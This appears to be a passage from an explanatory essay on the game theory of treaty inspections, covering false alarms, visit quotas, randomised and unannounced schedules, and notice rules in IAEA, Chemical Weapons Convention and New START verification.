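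Published rules are a weaker form of commitment. The IAEA's model agreement allows the agency to make some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The agency's glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as the usual detection probabilities for which inspectors calculate sample sizes. But the annual plan of activities for each state is an internal document, so outsiders who know the rules can't easily check whether the agency has followed them at a given plant.

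All this assumes that another visit is always possible. If the inspector has a fixed quota of visits per year, an inspectee that counts them knows when none are left, and no commitment by the inspector can then deter it from violating the treaty for the rest of the year.

### Random schedules at an airport and a port

Security forces have used the leadership idea outside arms control. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California. It chooses where to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. The program treats the police as the leader and assumes an attacker can watch long enough to learn how often each place is guarded. It computes probabilities that favour the more valuable targets, then uses them to draw the schedule at random.

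In the developers' simulations, ARMOR's schedules did better for the police than schedules that gave every location the same chance of being covered. The simulations used the same payoffs that ARMOR itself uses, so they test the calculation more than the protection of the airport.

The US Coast Guard introduced a related system, PROTECT, for boat patrols in the port of Boston in 2011. Its model assumes that attackers can make mistakes, but that serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. The developers compared patrols from before and after the change and found that the earlier, handmade schedules followed a weekly pattern that the new ones lacked. A team playing the attackers also judged the new patrols to be a stronger deterrent.

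This is evidence that the computer made patrols harder to predict, which people are bad at doing unaided. It can't show how many attacks the patrols prevented, because attacks on ports and airports are too rare. The two systems also had an easier task than a treaty inspectorate in one respect, because the police don't need to convince an attacker that the draw was fair. A state that receives three visits in a row will want proof that nobody singled it out.

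### The IAEA's false alarm rate

The IAEA chooses the false-alarm probability, α, before it runs a statistical test, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors have to investigate. The 2022 edition of its glossary says that α is generally small and gives 1% as an example. In tests for missing material, the agency traditionally sets the limits at two or three standard deviations on either side of zero. If errors are normally distributed, an honest operator's results would fall outside the limits about 4.6% of the time with two standard deviations and 0.3% with three.

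Some sources also give 5% for the false alarm probability. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an IAEA advisory group proposed numerical goals for this probability and the other planning quantities in 1977. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Henry Sokolski, the centre's director, still attributes the 5% to the glossary in his lecture slides, *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*. The entry number he gives belongs to a different term in the 2022 edition, so he appears to be using an older one.

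NEI Magazine reports more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024. If inspectors ran one test on each of 3,000 visits to honest operators, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 150 false alarms over the year, and a rate of 1% would produce 30. Now suppose three of those visits were to sites with a real violation, and inspectors had a 90% chance of finding each. Fewer than one alarm in fifty would be genuine at the 5% rate, and about one in twelve at the 1% rate.

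The real number of false alarms could be higher or lower. The false-alarm probability applies to each statistical test, and a visit to a plant that handles powders and liquids may involve several. Ten independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, give an honest plant almost a 10% chance of at least one. A visit where inspectors only count fuel assemblies and check seals should produce hardly any false alarms.

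Because most alarms are likely to be false, the agency can't treat an alarm as proof of a violation. It must investigate further when the operator's figure differs significantly from the inspector's measurement. If inspectors find defective items, they can draw up a follow-up sampling plan. Analysts check whether measurement uncertainty explains the discrepancy and whether similar discrepancies have built up over time. If the state's explanations and the routine inspections don't give the agency enough information, it may carry out a special inspection, subject to consultations with the state.

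The models treat this process as a single step. In Avenhaus and Krieger's version, the parties resolve a false alarm completely, each takes a fixed loss, and the game continues. A real dispute over missing material may never be fully resolved, and a state may then suffer part of the penalty for a violation it did not commit. In the model, this moves f closer to b, which raises the detection probability needed for deterrence.

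Sokolski wants the agency to tolerate false alarm rates above 5%. In the plutonium example, raising the rate from 5% to 10% would increase the detection probability from 64% to 76%, but would also double the number of false alarms. Under the leadership model, this makes sense where the inspectee's gain is large compared with its penalty. If a detection probability of 20% would deter a state, the extra alarms would achieve nothing. Better measurements would help in both cases, if the agency can get them. The size of the measurement errors at other kinds of site, including data centres, would depend on what inspectors can measure there.

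### Do false alarms change when to visit?

False alarms could also affect when inspectors visit. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) examined this for nuclear facilities in the European Union, where the IAEA and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had become interested in unannounced interim visits.

The model covers one facility and two interim inspections in a year. The inspector fixes both dates at the start without telling the operator. The operator can begin a violation at the start of the year or immediately after either visit, and a full stocktaking at the end of the year finds any violation the visits missed. The operator gains d per year while a violation goes undetected, loses b when the inspector detects it, and loses f for each false alarm.

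If each visit has a 50% chance of finding an existing violation and there are no false alarms, the paper's formulas put the visits at the end of the third and sixth months. With false alarms, both visits come earlier. An operator that waits until after a visit to start its violation risks a false alarm while it waits, which makes starting at once relatively more attractive. Earlier visits offset this by catching an early violation sooner.

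The size of the shift depends on αf/d, the expected cost of a false alarm as a share of a year's gain. If α is 5% and a false alarm costs a tenth of a year's gain, the first visit moves forward by less than two days and the second by a little more than two. The penalty needed for compliance rises only from 50% to 50.6% of a year's gain. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when choosing dates, even though resolving them can cause technical and organisational trouble.

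This conclusion holds only if αf/d is small. The same paper's numerical example sets it at 0.1, which would apply if α were 20% and a false alarm harmed the operator as much as half a year of violating would benefit it. The first visit then falls about a month earlier than it would without false alarms, and the second about six weeks earlier. An inspectorate with crude instruments would have to account for false alarms when scheduling visits to operators whom any accusation would seriously harm.

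In the model, the equilibrium inspection dates and both sides' payoffs are the same whether the inspector fixes both dates in January or chooses the second only after a false alarm has been clarified. This surprised the model's authors, because after the clarification the inspector knows that the operator had not yet cheated. They tentatively suggest that the operator adjusts its own probabilities of cheating and so cancels the advantage of that knowledge. An inspectorate that meets the model's assumptions could therefore plan the whole year in advance, which is also easier to organise.

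## Spreading a fixed number of visits over a year

If an agreement allows three visits a year and the third takes place in August, the inspectee knows that nobody will come again before January. An inspector with a *quota*, a fixed number of visits per period, therefore has to decide how many to use early and how many to hold back.

Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) studies this problem for treaties that limit military production and treaties that ban nuclear tests. Under a production limit, the inspector spreads its visits over a fixed period. Under a test ban, it spreads them over a series of earth tremors, any of which might be an explosion. The mathematics is the same for both, and the examples below use months.

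### Dresher's game

The game lasts n months, and the inspector has m visits, at most one per month. Each month the inspector decides whether to visit and the inspectee decides whether to violate, neither knowing the other's choice for that month. The inspectee sees every visit, so it always knows how many are left. A visit finds a violation if and only if both happen in the same month, and the game then ends.

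The same-month rule suits a suspicious tremor, which inspectors either investigate or don't, but is less suited to a hidden stockpile, which a later visit could still find.

Suppose that the inspectee has one violation in mind. Success is worth 1 to it, getting caught costs b, and complying all year is worth 0. Let w(n, m) be its expected gain with n months and m visits left. Each month the two sides then play a small game with these payoffs to the inspectee:

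| | Inspectee complies this month | Inspectee violates this month |
|---|---|---|
| **Visit** | w(n−1, m−1) | −b |
| **No visit** | w(n−1, m) | 1 |

If the inspectee complies, the game moves on to the next month, with one fewer visit left if the inspector used one. Each entry in the left-hand column is therefore the value of a shorter game, which has to be calculated first.

The game is easy to solve in two end cases. If no visits are left, the inspectee violates safely and gains 1. If there is a visit left for every remaining month, the inspector can come every month, so the inspectee complies and gains 0.

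The solution works backwards from there. With two months, one visit and a penalty of 1, an inspectee that complies in the first month gains 1 in the second if the inspector has already used its visit, and nothing if the inspector has saved it. If the inspector visits in the first month with probability p, waiting is worth p on average, and violating at once is worth −p + (1−p), or 1 − 2p. The two are equal when p is 1/3, and the inspectee's average gain is then also 1/3.

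With three months and one visit, the same calculation uses this 1/3 as the value of the game that follows if the inspector doesn't visit in the first month. The inspector then visits in the first month with probability 1/4, and the gain is 1/2. Starting from twelve months and three visits, the calculation requires solving 27 small games of this kind.

### The explicit solution

Von Stengel found a formula that makes the month-by-month calculation unnecessary. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i months out of n, and define

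s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m).

With n months and m visits left, the inspector should visit this month with probability

p = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m),

and the inspectee's expected gain is

w(n, m) = C(n−1, m) / s(n, m).

For twelve months and three visits, s(12, 3) is b³ + 12b² + 66b + 220 and s(11, 2) is b² + 11b + 55. The number of ways to choose three months out of eleven is 165. This gives the following results:

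| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Chance of a visit in January | Inspectee's expected gain | Chance that all three visits fall in October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 (25%) | 165/220 (0.75) | 0.5% |
| 1 | 67/299 (22%) | 165/299 (0.55) | 2.7% |
| 10 | 265/3080 (8.6%) | 165/3080 (0.05) | 43% |

A heavier penalty makes a visit in January less likely because it favors schedules with visits at the end of the year, as the last column shows. There are 220 ways to place three visits in twelve months, and without a penalty the inspector should pick each with equal probability. With a penalty of b, the formula multiplies a schedule's relative probability by 1 + b for every visit in an unbroken run of months that ends in December. With a penalty of 10, a schedule of March, November and December is 121 times as likely as one of March, June and September.

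If the penalty is heavy, a small chance of a visit is enough to deter a violation in January. The inspector can therefore save its visits for the end of the year, when an inspectee that has counted them could otherwise violate safely. In each row of the table, the inspectee's gain equals the chance that December goes unvisited. An inspectee that always waits until December, and violates only if no visits are left, succeeds in exactly the years without a December visit.

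The schedule for a penalty of 10 works only if the inspector has estimated the penalty correctly, though, because it keeps the chance of an early visit so low that the inspectee is almost indifferent between violating and complying. If the true penalty is 4 times the gain, a violation in January is worth 0.914 − 4 × 0.086, or about 0.57. Saving nearly all the visits for the last quarter would therefore be risky.

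### The gain never reaches zero

The inspectee's gain has C(n−1, m) in the numerator, which is at least 1 whenever there are fewer visits than months, so no penalty, however heavy, can reduce the gain to zero. Even with eleven visits in twelve months and a penalty of 1, the gain is 1/4095. Avenhaus and Krieger also find that the inspector has no strategy that fully deters violations in a more general version of the game.

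With a penalty of 10, the deterrence threshold, d/(b+d), is 1/11, or about 9%. Three visits in twelve months average 25% a month, almost three times the threshold, but some incentive to violate remains because once the inspector has used the last visit, the chance of another falls to zero for the rest of the year.

At a penalty of 100, the remaining gain from a violation is only about 0.00015, so a government that faced any other drawback or risk would have little reason to cheat. The problem is more serious at moderate penalties, or if the inspector picks its months completely at random instead of saving visits for later. Three visits chosen at random leave December unvisited in three years out of four, and on average 2.25 months remain after the last visit. That is much longer than the 7–10 days the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium metal into weapon parts.

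### Violations the inspector doesn't know about

The backward solution seems to assume that the inspector knows whether the inspectee has already violated in a month without a visit, since this determines which small game comes next. In practice, the inspector usually can't know this.

This doesn't matter if the inspectee wants only one violation. After a successful violation there is nothing left to catch, so all inspection plans are equally good. The inspector can therefore act as if the violation has not happened yet.

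Von Stengel proved that the same plan works if the inspectee intends several violations, at most one a month. The visit probability depends on the months left, the visits left and the penalty, but not on the number of violations the inspectee still intends. In the example with three months, one visit and a penalty of 1, the inspector visits with a probability of 1/4 in the first month and, if it hasn't yet used its visit, 1/3 in the second, whether the inspectee plans one violation or two. Von Stengel showed this algebraically but found no intuitive reason for it.

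The inspector also learns nothing during the year that would change its later probabilities, so it could draw all three dates in January, keep them secret, and get the same result.

Several violations are worth more to the inspectee than one. With twelve months, three visits and a penalty of 1, the inspectee's expected gain rises from 0.55 for one intended violation to 0.95 for two and 1.66 for as many as possible. These figures assume that the first detection ends the game and that the inspectee keeps what it gained earlier. In a version by Minoru Sakaguchi, which Avenhaus and Krieger describe, the game continues after a detection, and the expected gain from two intended violations is 1.10.

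The violations can also differ in value. In von Stengel's example, a violator steals nuclear material several times, and the last theft completes a bomb. If three thefts are needed and only the third has any value, the expected gain with a penalty of 1 is 84/299, or 0.28, about half the gain from a single decisive violation.

However, the inspector's plan does not depend on the inspectee's intentions only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained. Under that rule, a state caught at the first theft in the bomb example would face no penalty and would lose only the chance to continue. Real sanctions would hardly work this way. Avenhaus and Krieger remark that, as far as they know, none of the models that allow several violations came from studying a real inspection problem.

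### Visits that miss violations

Avenhaus and Krieger extend Dresher's game to visits that miss a violation with probability β. The outcome depends on whether a violator would still expect to lose by violating in a month with a visit.

If it would, the earlier solution still holds, but with the penalty b replaced by a smaller number, the inspectee's average loss from violating in a month with a visit, b(1−β) − β. With a penalty of 10 and visits that find half of all violations, this loss is 4.5. The inspectee's expected gain with three visits in twelve months then rises from 0.05 to 0.19, and the chance of a visit in January rises from 8.6% to 14.7%.

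If violating pays on average even in a month with a visit, the inspectee will violate at some point and is equally likely to choose any month. Each month, the inspector visits with a probability equal to the visits left divided by the months left. With three visits and twelve months, that probability starts at 1/4. Neither side's plan depends any longer on the size of the penalty.

False alarms make the problem much harder. Avenhaus and Krieger solve it for one visit in any number of periods and for two visits in three periods, and they consider a general solution for more visits infeasible.

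### When the quota runs out

So far, the inspector has not been bound to its plan. Under inspector leadership, the inspector announces the same monthly probabilities as before and is bound to them. Von Stengel shows that the inspectee then complies as long as any visits remain. After the last visit, the inspectee violates in every remaining month, up to the number of violations it intended.

Leadership, which means announcing a schedule and committing to it, still helps the inspector considerably. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and 0.5 from a detected one. Without commitment, it loses 0.87 on average with three visits in twelve months, whatever the penalty. As in Tsebelis's result, a heavier penalty changes the inspector's behaviour but not its losses. With commitment, its loss equals the inspectee's gain, which is 0.55 at a penalty of 1 and 0.05 at a penalty of 10.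 The heavier penalty now reduces violations, because it leads the inspector to announce a schedule that rarely uses up all three visits before December.

#### Is waiting a mistake?

Avenhaus and Krieger reject an argument they have heard from practitioners, that an operator could simply wait for the last inspection and then violate. They say waiting is not an equilibrium strategy in any of the games in their book. Von Stengel's result appears to contradict this, but it rests on different assumptions.

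In Dresher's game without leadership, waiting earns the inspectee as much as any other good plan against the inspector's equilibrium schedule. But always waiting isn't an equilibrium, because an inspector that expected it would save its visits until the end. Under leadership, the inspector has committed to its announced probabilities and can't respond this way, so the inspectee loses nothing by waiting.

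Another game in the book shows how much it matters whether the inspectee can change its mind. L. C. Thomas and Y. Nisgav published the original in 1976. A smuggler has to cross a strait within a fixed number of nights, before the contraband loses its value, and customs can patrol on only some of them. In Avenhaus and Krieger's version, the smuggler decides before the first night whether to smuggle at all. A smuggler who decides to go ahead must cross by the last night, even if customs is certain to patrol that night.

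A smuggler who waits for the patrols to run out may therefore have to cross on the night of the last one. If there are three patrols in twelve nights, and each always catches a smuggler who crosses that night, the smuggler stays at home once the penalty exceeds three times the gain. A fixed quota deters fully in this game, even though the smuggler can count patrols just as Dresher's inspectee can count visits.

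A fixed quota can also deter if the inspectee can't observe the visits, or has to choose the date of its violation in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger illustrate this with a museum whose night watchman works a 12-hour shift. A theft takes a quarter of an hour, so the night has 48 periods. If the penalty is three times the gain and the watchman always notices a theft in progress, the threshold for deterrence is a quarter of the periods, or twelve rounds a night, an average of one an hour.

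For treaty inspections, Dresher's assumptions seem closer to reality. A plant's operator will almost certainly notice an inspection team at the site, and a government can call off a planned violation when it knows that inspectors are coming. A programme that is difficult to stop once it has begun would be an exception, but it would probably also last longer than a month and be exposed to more than one visit.

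### Visits fixed only on average

The inspector can avoid running out of visits by not having a fixed number. Suppose that it visits each month with a probability of 1/4, independently of what happened before. The average is still three visits a year, but a visit in November no longer makes one in December less likely. In every month, a violation is worth

3/4 − b/4,

which is negative if the penalty is more than three times the gain. Above that point the inspectee does best to comply all year, including in December. At a penalty of 10, a violation would cost it 1.75 on average, whereas the fixed quota left it a small gain. If visits find only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed seven times the gain.

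This schedule also lets the inspector know less about the inspectee. It deters at any penalty above three times the gain, so the inspector doesn't need to know whether the penalty is 4 or 10 times the gain. At lower penalties the schedule doesn't deter, and the inspector needs more visits on average.

Von Stengel's suggestion of an agreed frequency with public randomisation could lead to a schedule like this, but he lists it only as a possible extension and does not analyse it.

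#### The average is not enough

Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a game in which the treaty fixes only the expected number of visits. They did so partly in response to practitioners who often argue that unpredictability must help the inspector, since another visit might always come. The inspector draws all its visit dates at the start, while the inspectee decides month by month when to violate. In *Analysis Of A Discrete Time Critical Time Se-No Inspection Game* (2020), Krieger examines a game with the same order of decisions and relates the results to Dresher's game and the smuggling game.

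In Avenhaus and Krieger's game, the inspector does no better with three visits on average than with exactly three. They proved this for short games and for a simplified version of any length, in which the inspectee ignores past visits, and they conjecture that it holds in general. They conclude that a planner must choose between the two on other grounds, such as ease of organisation.

But their inspectee is certain to violate once, like the original smuggler. It can't choose to comply for the rest of the year if the visits go badly for it, so it gains nothing by waiting for the quota to run out. An inspectee that can call off the violation does gain by waiting, so the two kinds of schedule are no longer equivalent.

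How the number of visits varies also matters. When unpredictability is the top priority, Avenhaus and Krieger offer a schedule that can produce any number of visits, from none at all to one in every period. With twelve monthly periods and an average of three visits a year, half of all years have no visits. In the other half, the inspector picks at random from the 4,095 possible schedules with at least one visit, which gives about six visits on average.

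As of January, each month has a 25% chance of a visit. But an inspectee that has had no visits by the end of June can be almost sure that it is in an empty year. The chance of a visit in July is then less than 1%, so the inspectee can violate with little risk. If it has had a visit, it can comply and try again next year. With independent monthly draws, the chance of a visit in July is 25% whatever happened earlier. To deter an inspectee that can wait, the inspector therefore needs a schedule in which past visits don't help predict future ones.

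#### What it costs

The price is that nobody knows in advance how many visits a site will receive. With an independent chance of 1/4 each month, the number for a single site varies as follows:

| Visits in the year | Share of years |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 1 or 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 or 5 | 30% |
| 6 or more | 5% |

The inspectorate has to keep staff available for the busy years, and an operator that expected three visits may object to the sixth. Governments that pay for inspections may also want to know why nobody visited a sensitive site in a given year.

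The uncertainty matters less to an inspectorate with many sites. Thirty sites with independent draws would need 90 visits a year on average, and in about 95% of years the total would be between 74 and 106, so the budget would need a reserve of less than a fifth. Each operator would still face the same uncertainty about visits to its own site.

A compromise is to draw independently each month but agree on a maximum number of visits per year. This brings back the problem of a quota, but in a milder form. With a maximum of six, the inspector would reach the limit before December in only about 3% of years, compared with 75% for three visits placed at random. With a maximum of eight, this would happen in about one year in 800, but the operator would have to accept up to eight visits in a year when the average is three.

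## Announced, short-notice and unannounced visits

In Dresher's game, a visit finds a violation only if both happen in the same month. But many violations can be detected for longer. If plutonium is removed from a store in February, a visit in August can still find that it is missing. The inspectee then tries to maximize the time before detection, and the inspector tries to minimize it.

The standard model of this contest again covers one facility for one year, with a stocktaking at the end that is certain to detect any violation. The inspector makes one interim visit before then. At first, we can assume that the inspector misses nothing on this visit.

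### When the operator sees the visit

Suppose first that the operator can see the visit, as in Dresher's game. The operator can start its violation on 1 January, or wait and start as soon as the inspectors have left. If the visit comes after a fraction t of the year, the violation lasts t in the first case and 1−t in the second. The inspector minimizes the longer of the two by visiting at mid-year, so the violation lasts six months.

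Hiding the date doesn't improve on this. Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to decide whether to visit at the end of March or the end of September. Whether an operator starts violating at once or waits until after the visit, it has either three or nine months before the next inspection, an average of six. Avenhaus and Krieger show that any random date with the same average gives the same result.

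The operator can also guarantee itself six months without knowing the date. It starts at once with a probability of one half and otherwise waits for the visit, which gives it

½t + ½(1−t) = ½

of a year on average, whatever t is. A secret date can't take this away, because the operator sees the visit when it happens and only then has to act.

In this model the operator decides only on 1 January and immediately after the visit. If it could start a violation at any moment, the coin toss would help it. It would wait until the end of March. If the inspectors came then, it would have nine months left. If they didn't, it would know they were coming in September and could start a six-month violation. The average is 7.5 months. With a fixed mid-year visit, the operator would gain nothing by waiting.

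In a model that Avenhaus and Morton Canty published in 2005, both sides decide step by step. As in the earlier model with two visits, the inspector gains nothing by waiting to decide when to visit. Without false alarms, the dates are the same as if the inspector had fixed them in January. If false alarms are very damaging, the solutions can be odd. With two visits that each find half of all violations, the formula puts the first visit on 1 January, right after the stocktaking, once the expected loss from a false alarm reaches about 29% of a year's gain. Avenhaus and Krieger think such solutions have no practical value.

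### When the operator has to plan blind

Some inspections are invisible to the operator, such as checks made through instruments or remote surveillance. Avenhaus points out that the mathematics is the same if the operator can see the visit but has already committed to a starting date for the violation. A theft that depends on a particular shift or shipment might be an example.

H. Diamond solved this version in 1982. His work also applies to machine reliability, where the "operator" is a machine that might break down at the worst possible moment.

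A fixed date no longer works well here, because secrecy now has some value and a fixed date gives it away. To find the right random date, consider an operator that thinks about starting one day later. The delay costs it a day of violation. But if the visit falls on exactly that day, the delay lets the operator avoid it and gain the whole rest of the year. The two effects balance if

chance of a visit on that day × days left in the year = 1.

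The chance of a visit should therefore be 1/365 on 1 January and 1/184 on 1 July. The daily chances add up to 1 by about 19 August, so the inspector never comes later than that. An operator that starts on 19 August has 134 days until the stocktaking, and it can't do better by starting earlier. The expected detection time is 134 days, or 4.4 months. This is 1/e of the year, or about 0.37, where e is the base of natural logarithms.

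The inspector can leave the last four months of the year without a visit because a violation that starts in September can last at most four months. The operator's best reply is to start violating on 1 January with a probability of 37% and otherwise on a random day up to 19 August.

To carry out the plan, the inspector draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits after a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year. If u is 0.5, the visit falls on about 24 May. Real inspectors can't turn up at any moment, so Avenhaus and Krieger suggest taking the nearest feasible date. This increases the expected detection time only slightly if there are enough dates to choose from. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, Krieger (2008) calculated an expected detection time of 0.39 of the year with twelve possible dates. With only two, it is 0.5, the same as for a visit that the operator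 can see.

The advantage of invisible visits grows with their number:

| Visits a year | Expected detection time if the operator sees them | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |
| 12 | 28 days | 15 days |

The visible visits in the table are evenly spaced. Diamond found that as the number of invisible visits, k, grows, the expected time to detection approaches 1/(2k + 2/3) of a year, which is close to half the time for the same number of visible visits.

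His schedule for several visits uses only one random number. With two visits, the first falls between 1 January and the beginning of June, and the second between then and mid-October. If the first is on 20 March, the second is always on 24 August. Anyone who noticed the first visit could work out the date of the second, so an inspectorate should not use this schedule for visits that the operator can see.

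### Visits that miss violations

Suppose now that a visit misses an existing violation with probability β. If the operator sees the visit, starting at once gains it t with probability 1−β and the whole year with probability β. Waiting still gains it 1−t. The two are equal when

t = (1−β)/(2−β),

and the expected detection time is then 1/(2−β) of a year. For a visit that the operator can't see, the corresponding time is e^(−(1−β)).

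| Chance that a visit finds the violation | Best date for a visible visit | Expected detection time, visible | Expected detection time, invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 July | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 80% | 11 June | 6.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 50% | 2 May | 8.0 months | 7.3 months |
| 20% | 2 March | 10.0 months | 9.8 months |

A visit that is likely to miss a violation should come earlier in the year, because a missed violation lasts until the end of the year, which makes starting early more attractive. Keeping the date of such a visit secret also achieves very little. Secrecy shortens the violation by 1.6 months if the visit is certain to detect it, but by less than a week if the visit finds only a fifth of violations. An inspectorate with weak instruments would do better to improve them than to work on surprise.

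#### The penalty needed

These times also determine when a violation pays. With d again as the gain per year of violation and b as the loss on detection, an operator that faces no false alarms complies when

- b/d > 1/(2−β), if it can see the visit
- b/d > e^(−(1−β)), if it cannot.

With perfect visits, the penalty must exceed 6 months' gain if the operator sees the visit and 4.4 months' gain if it doesn't. A penalty worth 5 months' gain would therefore deter only an operator that doesn't see the visit.

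Formula 4.8 in Avenhaus's 2004 paper gives the condition for an unseen visit the wrong way round, with the operator violating if the penalty is above the limit. In chapter 9 of the later book by Avenhaus and Krieger, the operator violates if the penalty is below the limit. This must be correct, since a heavier penalty can't make violating more attractive. The text of the 2004 paper agrees with the book, concluding that an unseen visit lowers the penalty needed to deter a violation.

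Once the penalty is above the limit for a visible visit, the inspector has some freedom in choosing the date. It must come late enough that the operator gains nothing by waiting for it, and early enough that starting on 1 January doesn't pay either. Without false alarms, this means

1 − b/d ≤ t ≤ (b/d − β)/(1−β).

Marc Kilgour used the term *cone of deterrence* for the set of visit dates that deter a violation. If the penalty equals eight months of the violator's gain and visits find every violation, any date from the beginning of May to the end of August deters. If visits find only 80% of violations, the range ends at the end of July. The range shrinks to a single date as the penalty falls towards the limit.

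That last date is (1−β)/(2−β), as in the table above. It lies inside the cone whenever a cone exists, so an inspector can use it without knowing the penalty.

The same fixed dates also deter an operator that can't see the visit. With one perfect visit a year, deterrence therefore requires a secret random date only if the penalty is worth between 4.4 and 6 months' gain from violating. An announced date deters just as well if the penalty is larger, and no date deters if it is smaller, although a secret one still shortens the violation.

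### Thirty-six possible models

The results depend so much on what the operator can see that a planner has to settle this before using any of the formulas. In a 2010 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Avenhaus and Krieger listed the main choices:

| Question | Possible assumptions |
|---|---|
| Who can adapt plans during the year? | Neither side, only the operator, or both |
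| When can visits and violations begin? | At any moment, or only on certain dates |
| What does the inspector want? | Detection as early as possible, or within a critical time |
| What errors can a visit make? | None, missed violations only, or false alarms as well |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. The study analysed four in detail, all about detecting violations as early as possible, and applied them to a store for spent fuel and a plant that makes fuel elements. It left out inspectors who adapt their plans during the year, because the authorities would find this hard to organise. The 2020 book also lists 36 models but counts them differently. It adds the case in which only the inspector adapts, and covers critical times only with separate dates.

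The case in which only the operator adapts seems the most realistic for in-person visits. *On the Distribution of Unannounced Interim Inspections in Time* (2009) used it to plan visits to nuclear facilities in the European Union. Unpredictable dates have no benefit in this case, yet the IAEA was replacing some scheduled visits with unannounced ones at the time.

That objection to the agency's policy looks serious, but it assumes that a violation remains visible until someone finds it.

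### When the traces disappear

Suppose an operator misuses a plant for 30 days and the traces last another 15. The evidence window L is then 45 days. If inspectors always come on 1 July and 31 December, they can find only violations that start in the 45 days before either date. If the operator starts on 2 January, the traces will be gone by mid-February, and the July inspection will have no chance of detecting the violation, however good the inspectors are.

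Now suppose that the inspectorate still makes two visits a year on average, but with the same independent chance, 2/365, every day. The probability that at least one falls within the 45 days is

1 − (1 − 2/365)^45, or about 22%.

The budget for visits is the same, but the chance of detection has risen from zero to 22%. That chance is just enough to deter a violation if the penalty is four times the gain and a visit always finds the evidence. Each day's draw has to be independent of the others, as with the monthly draws described earlier.

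Surprise visits have an advantage over predictable ones mainly when a violation leaves no lasting trace, such as a computation recorded only in logs that someone can delete. A predictable visit can work just as well for missing plutonium.

Rules can also require operators to preserve evidence. At some plants that make reactor fuel, the operator regularly files declarations in an electronic "mailbox" that it can't alter afterwards, and keeps the declared material on site for an agreed time. An inspector who arrives at short notice can then check material that came in days earlier. In the model, this rule lengthens L, which raises the chance of detection without adding visits.

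### What notice does to a visit

An operator that learns on Monday that inspectors are coming on Wednesday can use the time to remove equipment, delete records or stop the work. A simple way to model this is to assume that advance notice lowers the probability that the visit finds the violation.

Suppose a visit without notice finds a violation in 80 of 100 cases. In 30 of those 80, the evidence is something nobody can remove quickly, such as contamination in a ventilation system or a gap in the inventory. In the other 50, the operator could remove the evidence, and the clean-up is equally likely to take any time up to 48 hours. If the penalty is four times the gain, the deterrence threshold is 20%, and the last column shows how likely a visit must be to reach that threshold.

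| Notice | Chance that the visit finds the violation | Visit probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 78% | 26% |
| 24 hours | 55% | 36% |
| 48 hours or more | 30% | 67% |

With two days' notice, the inspector has to visit almost three times as often. If the penalty were only twice the gain, the threshold would be 33%, and visits with two days' notice would not deter violations even if they were certain to happen.

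The figures are invented, but the pattern probably holds for most sites. The effect of notice depends on how long it is compared with the time a clean-up takes. In the example, extending notice from two days to a week makes no difference, because two days is enough for the operator to remove everything it can. Shortening it from two hours to nothing gains only two percentage points.

Cleaning up a site can also create evidence. In June 1991, Iraqi officials kept IAEA inspectors out of a military site at Abu Ghraib for three days. By the time the inspectors got in, the equipment they were looking for was gone. A few days later, inspectors at another site near Fallujah photographed trucks driving the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The delay had made the search harder, but moving large machines in a hurry exposed the programme.

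A full stocktaking goes better with notice, because the operator has to stop the process, lay out the material and prepare lists. A team that arrived without warning might find the material spread through pipes and furnaces, where it is hard to measure. Inspectorates therefore have good reason to announce the annual stocktaking and keep surprise for the lighter visits in between.

### The rules in actual treaties

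Negotiators have reached very different compromises. The table gives the main rules of the IAEA's model agreement and Additional Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons.

| Type of visit | Minimum notice | Limit on visits |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | 24 hours for plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, otherwise a week; some inspections may be unannounced | Maximum number of inspector-days |
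| IAEA short-notice random inspection | Usually hours, under arrangements for the plant | Counts as routine inspection |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already visiting the site | No fixed number, but not "mechanistically or systematically" |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine, Schedule 2 | 48 hours | Two a year per plant site |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine, Schedule 3 | 120 hours | Two a year per plant site, and a ceiling for each country |
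| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival in the country | No fixed number |
| New START | 32 hours before arrival in the country | 18 a year for each side |

*Complementary access* is the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA, including to buildings that hold no nuclear material. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them, but that also have some civilian uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry produces in large quantities. A *challenge inspection* is a visit that one member state demands because it suspects another of a violation.

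The notice periods in the table are not directly comparable, because some run until the inspectors reach the site and others only until they reach the country. A challenge inspection can give a state five days' warning before inspectors enter the perimeter, as much as the notice for a routine Schedule 3 inspection, although it seems to give the least warning of the chemical inspections. The state gets 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival and may then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors in.

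The convention's rules on monitoring exits are meant to make up for the delay. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the inspected state must start recording the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors can monitor the exits themselves once they reach the perimeter. This makes it difficult to remove a reactor vessel from the site but does little to stop someone from rinsing it. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work.

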